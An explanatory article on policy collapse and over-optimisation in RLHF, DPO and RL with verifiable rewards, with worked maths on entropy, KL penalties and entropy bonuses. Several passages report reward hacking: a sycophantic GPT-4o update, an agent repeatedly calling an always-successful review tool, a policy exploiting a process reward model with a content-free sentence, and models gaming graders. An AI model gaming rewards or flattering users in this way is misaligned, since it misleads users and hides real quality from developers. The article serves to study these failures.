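# Entropy bonuses and early stopping in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

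## What can go wrong when a language model is trained on preferences?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, use them to build a numerical score, and adjust the model so that its responses score higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Preference-based fine-tuning can narrow the model to a few kinds of output, which researchers call policy collapse. It can also keep raising the score after the quality that people wanted has started to fall, which is called over-optimisation. Defences include an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping some randomness in its outputs, and early stopping, which ends training while the score is still rising.

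OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes in unusual detail a mild case in which the company's models habitually put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but the habit grew with later models. When OpenAI looked more closely at GPT-5.4, it found that most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic.

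OpenAI traced a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to a reward it had built to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, the reward tended to score responses with creature words higher than responses to the same task without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and said that reusing some of a model's own outputs as examples for later training could reinforce it. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI addressed the habit in that model by adding an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

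OpenAI wanted its model to be playful, but its score for playfulness happened to run higher for one kind of word, including "goblin", which nobody had asked for. A reviewer reading answers one at a time would have had little reason to object, since a single mention of a goblin is harmless. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such habits, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the context needs, and says that identifying one takes repeated observations. The case partly fits both failures, because the training rewarded behaviour that its designers did not intend and the model's metaphors drifted towards one theme. OpenAI published no figures on overall quality or entropy, so the size of either effect is unknown.

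### The training pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a pretrained model that was given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with news items and stray web text.

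In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on examples of prompts with good responses until the model answers in the format of an assistant. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference model*, the fixed starting point against which developers measure later changes. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, used on the order of 10,000 examples for this step, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

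Next come the human comparisons. For each prompt the model writes two or more responses, and a person marks which is better. A *reward model* has to turn these choices into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and developers fit it with a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

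Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With a three-point lead, it predicts 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training program does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice, which is 0.31 when the chosen response is one point ahead and 1.31 when it is one point behind.

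This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers can conclude from a rising average during later training only that responses are moving towards those that this particular reward model ranks higher.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the *policy* (a probability distribution over responses to a prompt), writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well and lowers that of the others. The score is the *proxy reward*: it stands in for the quality that people actually care about. To keep the policy from wandering too far, developers subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

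average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions and β sets the weight of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution, as Lambert shows: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards one point apart. At β = 1 the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Real training only approaches this solution, but the example gives an idea of how much hangs on the setting of β.

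Three algorithms for the last step will come up repeatedly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the expected reward at each token, and removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits the extra network and compares each response's reward with the average and spread of rewards in a group of responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) also samples several responses per prompt, and subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward.

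Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a response is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the human comparisons, widening the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. This reward is still a proxy, though it is now part of the policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of these methods, cites work by Rafailov and colleagues in which DPO over-optimised in the same pattern as RLHF, in some cases before completing one pass through the data.

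### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose a policy has four candidates for its next token. If each has probability 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats per token, the maximum for four options. If one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats, and the policy almost always picks the likeliest token.

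Entropy per token is easily confused with entropy per response. The entropy per response is the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over the responses the policy might write. A policy that writes 100 tokens at 0.17 nats each has about 17 nats per response. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher total entropy, even when each token is nearly certain. Entropy also measures variety in wording, whether or not the ideas differ, so ten phrasings of the same advice add as much to it as ten different pieces of advice.

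KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the probability of a response under the policy and q its probability under the reference model. Say the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and training shifts the split to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats per response. If nothing has changed it is zero. Swap the two distributions and the answer is 0.51, so the order matters, and KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it one. In the order that RLHF uses, the penalty is heaviest when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference model would hardly ever write.

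### Two failures that can occur separately

*Policy collapse* occurs when the policy concentrates its probability on a narrow set of outputs. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training continues after increases in the proxy reward stop improving true quality. An invented example shows how different the two problems can be.

A model can answer a request for a birthday greeting in eight ways. Four greetings are plain, and people would rate each of them 8 out of 10. The other four are gushing, and people would give them 3. The reference model finds all eight equally likely. Developers train one copy against a reward model whose scores match the human ratings, and another against a faulty reward model that gives the plain greetings 8 and the gushing ones 9. The runs could end like this:

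| Policy | Where its probability goes | Entropy (nats per response) | KL from reference (nats per response) | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Evenly over all eight | 2.08 | 0 | 5.5 (accurate model) or 8.5 (faulty model) | 5.5 |
| Narrow but good | 97% on one plain greeting, 1% on each of the other three | 0.17 | 1.91 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Varied but gaming its reward | Evenly over the four gushing greetings | 1.39 | 0.69 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

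The narrow policy writes almost the same good greeting for everyone. The varied policy has kept much of its entropy, but its true quality fell from 5.5 to 3.0 while the proxy reward rose. Anyone who judged these runs by entropy alone would worry about the narrow policy instead of the varied one. They would make the same mistake using KL divergence, since the narrow policy has moved nearly three times as far from the reference model.

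The narrow policy earned an average reward of 8.0, and an even spread over the four plain greetings would have earned the same, so the average reward gave no reason to keep or lose the variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger, more general argument that maximising expected reward itself causes narrowing. On this view, faulty rewards contribute but do not explain why the problem persists in carefully tuned runs. This narrowing is commonly called "mode collapse", and several teams have measured it in RLHF models.

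The harm is hard to see in any one response. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurements that fail without anyone noticing, describes runs in which the reward improves, KL divergence settles and individual outputs score highly. The harm shows only across many outputs, in how varied they are, how many tasks the model can cover and how well it handles a reworded prompt. It affects someone who asks for ten greetings, for example, but not someone who asks for one.

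Over-optimisation, by contrast, is visible in single responses if someone checks them with something other than the reward model. It resembles overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. But in Lambert's account, an over-optimised policy does earn higher scores from the reward model, on new prompts as well as old, and those scores no longer track what people want. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and strings of rare tokens that happen to score well. These are also examples of *reward hacking*, or earning reward in a way its designers did not intend.

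A more serious case than the goblins came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it. The company withdrew the update three days later. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* summarises OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have delayed the release.

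Researchers disagree somewhat about how often this happens. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is only an approximation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, treats a gap between proxy and target as something to measure case by case, since a better proxy score can go with better, unchanged or worse results. These positions are fairly close. An imperfect reward leaves room for over-optimisation if training optimises it hard enough, but whether a particular run has reached that point has to be measured, and true quality often improves for a while before it declines.

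The two failures can also occur together. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a model trained to make slide decks by calling software tools, using GRPO with β set to zero. One tool reviewed the deck and always reported success, and every successful step earned a bonus of 0.01. The policy eventually called only that tool. Average reward meanwhile rose from about −1 to about −0.1, so the run appeared to be improving. The researchers had at first taken the spread of rewards midway through the run as a sign of healthy variety, but it was left-over behaviour from the original model.

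*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that training with GRPO led to different exploits of two process reward models, which are learned rewards that score the steps of a worked solution, here in mathematics. One reward model mainly penalised wrong steps, and the policy collapsed to the single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which has no mathematics in it and so no errors to penalise. Against the other, the policy produced elaborate, fluent and flawed reasoning, and 43% of the gain in reward came from style. A check on the variety of outputs would have caught the first exploit at once, but catching the second required checking the mathematics.

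### Learned rewards and automatic checks

In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, developers can often replace the reward model with a *verifiable reward*, which comes from an automatic check that the final answer matches the known one or that the code passes its tests. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, went through a short stage of this training after its preference training. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied mainly on verifiable rewards, then combined them with preference-based ones in a final stage.

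Models can also game automated checks. Lambert mentions models that exploit graders and test software instead of solving the task. But a program that compares a final answer with the correct one works the same way throughout training, whereas a reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from the kinds of responses people compared in its training data.

Much of the evidence on entropy now comes from training on verifiable rewards. If a policy can narrow under a perfectly accurate reward, then findings about how it narrows should hold in outline for learned preferences too. The numbers may differ, because a mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so a narrow policy loses less there than on a request for a poem, and because many reasoning runs omit the KL penalty. Findings about over-optimisation are harder to transfer, because score and quality do not gradually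 drift apart when the final answer is checked correctly.

### What each defence was meant for

The entropy bonus was meant to counter policy collapse. It adds τ × H to the training objective, where τ is a weight that the developer chooses, so the narrow policy in the greeting example would score higher on this objective if it spread its probability over all four plain greetings. Early stopping was meant to counter over-optimisation. The developer tracks a measure of quality that the policy is not trained on, and ends the run or returns to an earlier checkpoint when the proxy reward rises but that measure does not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* divides the failures similarly, attributing over-optimisation to errors in the proxy reward and mode collapse to weak regularisation, meaning too little restraint on how far the policy can move. It lists early stopping among the remedies for over-optimisation,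 and the KL penalty among the remedies for both.

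## Why does the range of outputs shrink, and by how much?

Developers need an entropy bonus only if training reduces entropy. It usually does, and the explanation starts with the arithmetic of a single update.

### What one update does to entropy

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each token's e^logit by the sum of e^logit over all tokens. Suppose an update raises the logit of a token with probability p by a small amount ε and leaves the other logits unchanged. That token's probability rises by about ε × p × (1 − p), and every other token's probability falls by the same fraction, about ε × p.

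To get the effect on entropy, multiply each change in probability by the negative logarithm of that probability and add up the results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, reduce the sum to one line:

change in H ≈ −ε × p × (H + ln p)

Rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's probability p is above e^−H, and raises it if p is below. Penalizing a token does the reverse. The threshold e^−H is the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy H.

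If four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats per token. A small increase in a token's logit lowers the entropy if the token's probability is above 0.39 and raises it if the probability is below 0.39. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.041 nats, while raising one rare token's logit by the same amount raises it by about 0.014 nats.

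Entropy falls because the tokens that earn above-average reward tend to be the ones the policy already favours. Wang and colleagues show that under GRPO, if a token's reward were unrelated to its probability, the effects of rewarding some tokens and penalising others would cancel on average, to a first approximation.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance. Let A be a token's advantage, meaning its reward compared with the average, and let η be the learning rate. For an algorithm called natural policy gradient, one step gives

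change in H ≈ −η × Cov(ln p, A)

and for the ordinary policy gradient A is multiplied by p inside the covariance. In the four-token example, suppose the likely token is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.7, the advantages are 0.3 and −0.7, and the covariance is 0.41, so entropy falls. If one of the rare tokens is the right one, the covariance is −0.14 and entropy rises.

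A reasonably competent model is mostly in the first situation. Cui and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on verifiable rewards and found that the covariance stayed positive throughout, with a curve much like that of the entropy loss. The covariance was highest on easy prompts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tokens of a similar run with verifiable rewards by whether their updates raise or lower entropy. The tokens that lower entropy consistently outweighed those that raise it.

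These derivations assume that training can adjust each logit separately, but an update to a real network changes many at once. The measured curves suggest that the approximation is good enough. It does not depend on the source of the reward, so it also applies to a learned reward model, although a KL penalty adds a separate effect.

### A fitted law for performance and entropy

Cui and colleagues also found a regularity in how accuracy and entropy move together. They trained 11 base models, of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Accuracy on held-out problems followed

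R = −a × e^H + b

where R is accuracy, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. The quantity e^H is the effective number of equally likely next tokens. When entropy reaches zero it equals 1, so the law implies a ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a policy at 0.5 nats per token would score 37%, and no amount of further training would take it past 50%.

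Using a fit to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming. The constants a and b hardly changed across three training algorithms, so the researchers concluded that these constants reflect the model and its data.

They describe the policy as trading entropy for performance. The fit alone cannot establish that, because entropy fell steadily while accuracy rose in these runs, and a formula can easily relate two such curves whether or not one causes the other. The researchers warn that the law may not be universal, since teams that started from other models or trained on text the policy did not generate saw different patterns. The law is also poorly suited to learned preferences. In the formula, R can only rise as entropy falls, so it cannot describe a run in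 which true quality peaks and then declines.

Low entropy may be harmful even where accuracy is good. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which also studies training with verifiable rewards, associates greater loss of entropy with worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

### The target itself can be narrow

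Even perfect training might not preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective and found that common settings make it narrow. For any two responses A and B, the optimal policy satisfies

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = ln(ref(A) / ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

where ref is the probability under the reference model. At β = 0.001, a value the researchers call commonly used, a lead of 0.1 in reward makes one of two equally likely responses about 10^43 times as probable as the other. A learned reward model could easily be wrong by 0.1, in which case the optimal policy stakes everything on an error.

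If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the responses keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. With verifiable rewards, every correct answer usually earns 1, so a correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer, even with a weaker KL penalty.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the policy favors. In one simulation, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a less familiar answer had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at a β of about 0.13. The policy should favor the familiar answer above that value and the higher-reward answer below it, and the simulated policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Keeping both answers in roughly equal measure requires a β close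 to this crossover, which in a real task is different for every pair of responses.

Researchers have often attributed the narrowing of outputs to the direction of the KL divergence, and some have proposed swapping the two distributions. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues found that either direction can give a broad or a narrow optimum, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model. Their first version referred to "unimodal" targets, but they worded the later conference abstract a little more cautiously, referring to a concentration of probability.

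*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the KL penalty as a force that opposes narrowing and that developers have to tune. This is more useful than the conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That paper correctly proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the KL-penalised optimum, but a response with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice.

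### Raters who prefer typical text

The comparisons that people make for the reward model may also favour narrow outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators have a typicality bias: between two equally good responses, they prefer the more conventional one. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and tend to think it truer. The researchers model the reward as

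r = true quality + α × ln ref(response) + noise

so that a positive α means extra reward for text that a base model finds likely.

They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more likely response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

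Putting this reward into the KL-penalised objective raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two jokes are equally funny and the reference model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, the split becomes 65 to 35. With β = 0.1, it becomes 94 to 6. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

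Among equally correct answers, a conventional one may be clearer or better organised, in which case raters are right to find it more helpful. The effect on variety is the same either way, because the reward model learns that likely text scores well, and the covariance between probability and reward becomes positive. More data would not remove the bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can contain this bias, because it is present in the population of raters.

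### How much variety is lost

Why the range of outputs shrinks, and by how much, depends on which kind of variety is measured. Variety can mean differences among a model's answers to the same request, differences in how it answers different requests, or differences between its answers and those of other models. Robert Kirk and colleagues measured the first two in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) and found that RLHF reduced both.

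Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the most thorough recent measurements of repetition within one prompt, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. A separate model converted each response to a vector representing its meaning. The average distance between responses to the same prompt was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final reasoning model ("Think") and 0.11 for the final chat model ("Instruct"). By another measure, the 16 responses were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct ones before post-training and 1.8 afterward.

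The variety of wording did not shrink in the same way. On story prompts, a measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer watching entropy per token could easily miss that the stories had become more similar. A language model acting as judge preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

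Some of the lost variety was in incorrect answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses alone, for six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained, so most of it was a real loss of alternatives. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The percentages are unknown for open-ended writing, where narrowing probably matters most, because its responses can't be marked correct or incorrect.

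The most extreme figures come from requests for a random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts that called for a uniform choice among options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the most likely option led by over 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. The models could often describe the distribution they failed to sample from, so the missing options are not entirely lost. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that in creative writing, asking a model for five responses with their probabilities, instead of one response, recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

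Habits that persist across prompts are harder to express in a single number. OpenAI's goblins are one example, and many others appear in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that Gemma models favour the name Elara and some other models favour Elias. It also cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In that case, copying a narrow set of examples was enough to produce the habit without any reward.

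*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. When asked simply to pick a word, they said "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. The less common answers were sometimes concentrated too. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

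People's answers vary more than the models' do. In 20 categories for which psychologists had recorded people's first answers, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' responses on average and 36% of the people's. The comparison is rough, because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could. But a wider range of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would increase the gap.

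Parikh also found wide differences between models. Newer releases gave more conventional answers than older ones in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models gave less conventional ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, on some datasets, some models' outputs are more varied than the human text they should match.

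### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

Early suspicion of RLHF came partly from the behavior of a model that was not trained with it. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a writer known as Janus, showed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose 97 disproportionately often when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Many readers attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

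*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared that model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both. The RLHF model did not favor 97. On another prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, and the models' entropy ranking was not consistent across four prompts. The post suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks, might explain the results.

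The post admits that this evidence was thin, since it covered only a handful of prompts, OpenAI's interface showed only some of the probabilities, and nobody outside the company knew exactly how it had trained the models. A commenter raised the deeper objection that next-token entropy can be high even when a model's stories are all alike, because the model may have plenty of choices at each token and still end every story with a wedding party. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous than text-davinci-002 at poetry. An addition to the post also acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed lower entropy after RLHF.

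Open models now allow a better test, because researchers can measure the same model after each stage of training. In the table, "variety in meaning" is the average distance between a model's responses, as a percentage of the base model's average. Entropy is in nats per one-word answer, converted from bits.

| Model | Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL with verifiable rewards | Measured by |
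|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Variety in meaning | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Variety in meaning | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Entropy | 2.21 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Parikh |
| OLMo 3 7B | Entropy | 2.11 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.99 | Parikh |
| Tülu 3 8B | Entropy | 2.72 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.08 | Parikh |

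Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest drop in every row. Parikh's figures probably exaggerate this drop, because a base model continues text instead of answering, and part of the change comes from learning to answer. The base models also ranked the popular answers highly before any fine-tuning, so this stage seems to narrow the output to answers that were already favored. The choice of examples matters too. Olmo's Think model learned from the outputs of two other models, and it lost far more variety at this stage than Instruct, whose examples came from more sources. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the variety that Think had lost.

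Other researchers have found the opposite order. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Liu found supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for 40–79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, the answers to each question all had the same meaning. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured the distance between different models' outputs, which was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It did not treat base models as comparable, so it did not measure the loss during supervised fine-tuning. The studies also disagree because they measure different things, and because a model whose outputs have already narrowed has less diversity to lose at the next stage.

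Later work supports the Conjecture post's main point, that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model at least as much as reinforcement learning. But preference training can also narrow a model. In Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety. The post's argument about the KL penalty is weaker than it looks, because the penalty usually keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model, which may already have lost most of its variety. None of these stage-by-stage comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, the method in the original dispute, because their preference stage uses DPO and their reinforcement learning uses automatic checks.

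### When the entropy goes

Most of the drop in entropy comes early in a reinforcement learning run. In the 2,400-step runs that Cui and colleagues studied, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. Xu and colleagues saw entropy start at about 0.25 nats per token, drop sharply within 50 steps and soon approach zero.

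The covariance formula explains why entropy falls more slowly over time. If the likely token in the four-token example reaches a probability of 0.97 and the others fall to 0.01 each, the covariance drops from 0.41 to 0.13, because the model now picks the same token almost every time. A run with a learned reward and a KL penalty should also lose entropy fastest near the start, but its timings may be quite different from these, which come from runs with verifiable rewards.

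Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and these kept 93% of the base model's variety. Cui and colleagues also started from base models but saw entropy fall almost to zero. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues tracked entropy per token on the training problems, while the Olmo figure is for variety in meaning over 15 tasks, many of them unlike the training problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that entropy fell faster on prompts inside the training domain than on those outside it. Olmo 3 Instruct fits the same pattern. Its reinforcement learning stage removed only 5% of the base model's variety on average, but 37% on a set of school mathematics problems.

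## How does an entropy bonus keep a policy from collapsing?

An entropy bonus changes which policy is best. If training maximises average reward alone, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or divides it in any proportion among responses that tie for the highest score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would be true even with a perfect reward and complete exploration.

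A full distribution may still be useful for a task such as translation, where a user wants one good answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that it gives developers a measure of the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor, though they accept that there is a case for caring only about the best output.

### The objective and its optimum

With the bonus, training maximises

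average reward + τ × H

Let H be the entropy over whole responses to one prompt, and suppose for now that the policy can take any distribution. If a response has reward r and probability p under the policy, then H is the average of −ln p, and the objective is the average of r − τ ln p. The bonus therefore adds more to the reward of rarer responses.

To find the best policy, consider the distribution

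p* = e^(r/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(r/τ) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r = τ ln p* + τ ln Z, and substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

average reward + τ × H = τ ln Z − τ × KL(policy ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when the policy equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the only optimum. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) give a more general version of this derivation in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. They call τ the temperature and the optimum the Boltzmann policy.

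Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. The optimum depends on τ as follows:

| τ | Answer worth 1.0 | Answer worth 0.9 | Answer worth 0 | Average reward | Entropy (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | effectively 0% | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

As τ approaches zero, the probability of the best answer approaches one. At τ = 0.1, the policy still gives the second-best answer more than a quarter of the time and almost never gives the worthless one, which is roughly what a developer would want. At τ = 1, it gives the worthless answer about one time in six, and the average reward falls to 0.80.

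At the optimum, reward and bonus add up to the same total for every answer. With τ = 0.1, the totals are 1.0 + 0.03, 0.9 + 0.13 and 0 + 1.03, which all equal 1.03, so the policy cannot gain by moving probability from one answer to another. Answers with equal rewards therefore get equal probability.

The optimum depends on the size of the gaps between rewards relative to τ, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. The spread of scores varies between reward models, so a value of τ that works with one may make the bonus far too weak or too strong with another.

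The same balance appears in a single update. In the four-token example from the discussion of entropy loss, the next token had probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the likely token earned a reward of 1. The reward pushes that token's logit up by an amount proportional to p × (r − average reward), which is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The bonus pushes it down in proportion to τ × p × (H + ln p), which is 0.41τ. The two cancel at τ = 0.51. With a smaller τ, the likely token's probability keeps rising until they cancel at a higher value.

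Both forces contain the factor p, so they are very weak for a token that the policy almost never picks. A bonus is therefore better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. If a good alternative has already fallen to a probability of one in a million, the bonus can bring it back only very slowly.

### The entropy bonus inside the KL penalty

The usual RLHF objective already contains an entropy bonus, because the KL penalty splits into two terms. Writing q for a response's probability under the reference model,

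−β × KL(policy ‖ reference) = β × H + β × (average of ln q)

The first term is an entropy bonus with weight β. The second rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. For example, a response with a reference probability of one in a million loses 13.8β, while one with a probability of one half loses only 0.7β.

To see what each term does, give the three answers a reference model that strongly favours the worthless one, perhaps because it is a stock reply. Its probabilities are 15%, 15% and 70%. The table gives the optimal share of each answer, in the same order as before:

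| What training adds to the reward | Weight of 1 | Weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 44%, 40%, 16% | 73%, 27%, 0% |
| Log-probability under the reference model only | 0%, 0%, 100% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Both, which is the KL penalty | 28%, 25%, 47% | 73%, 27%, 0% |

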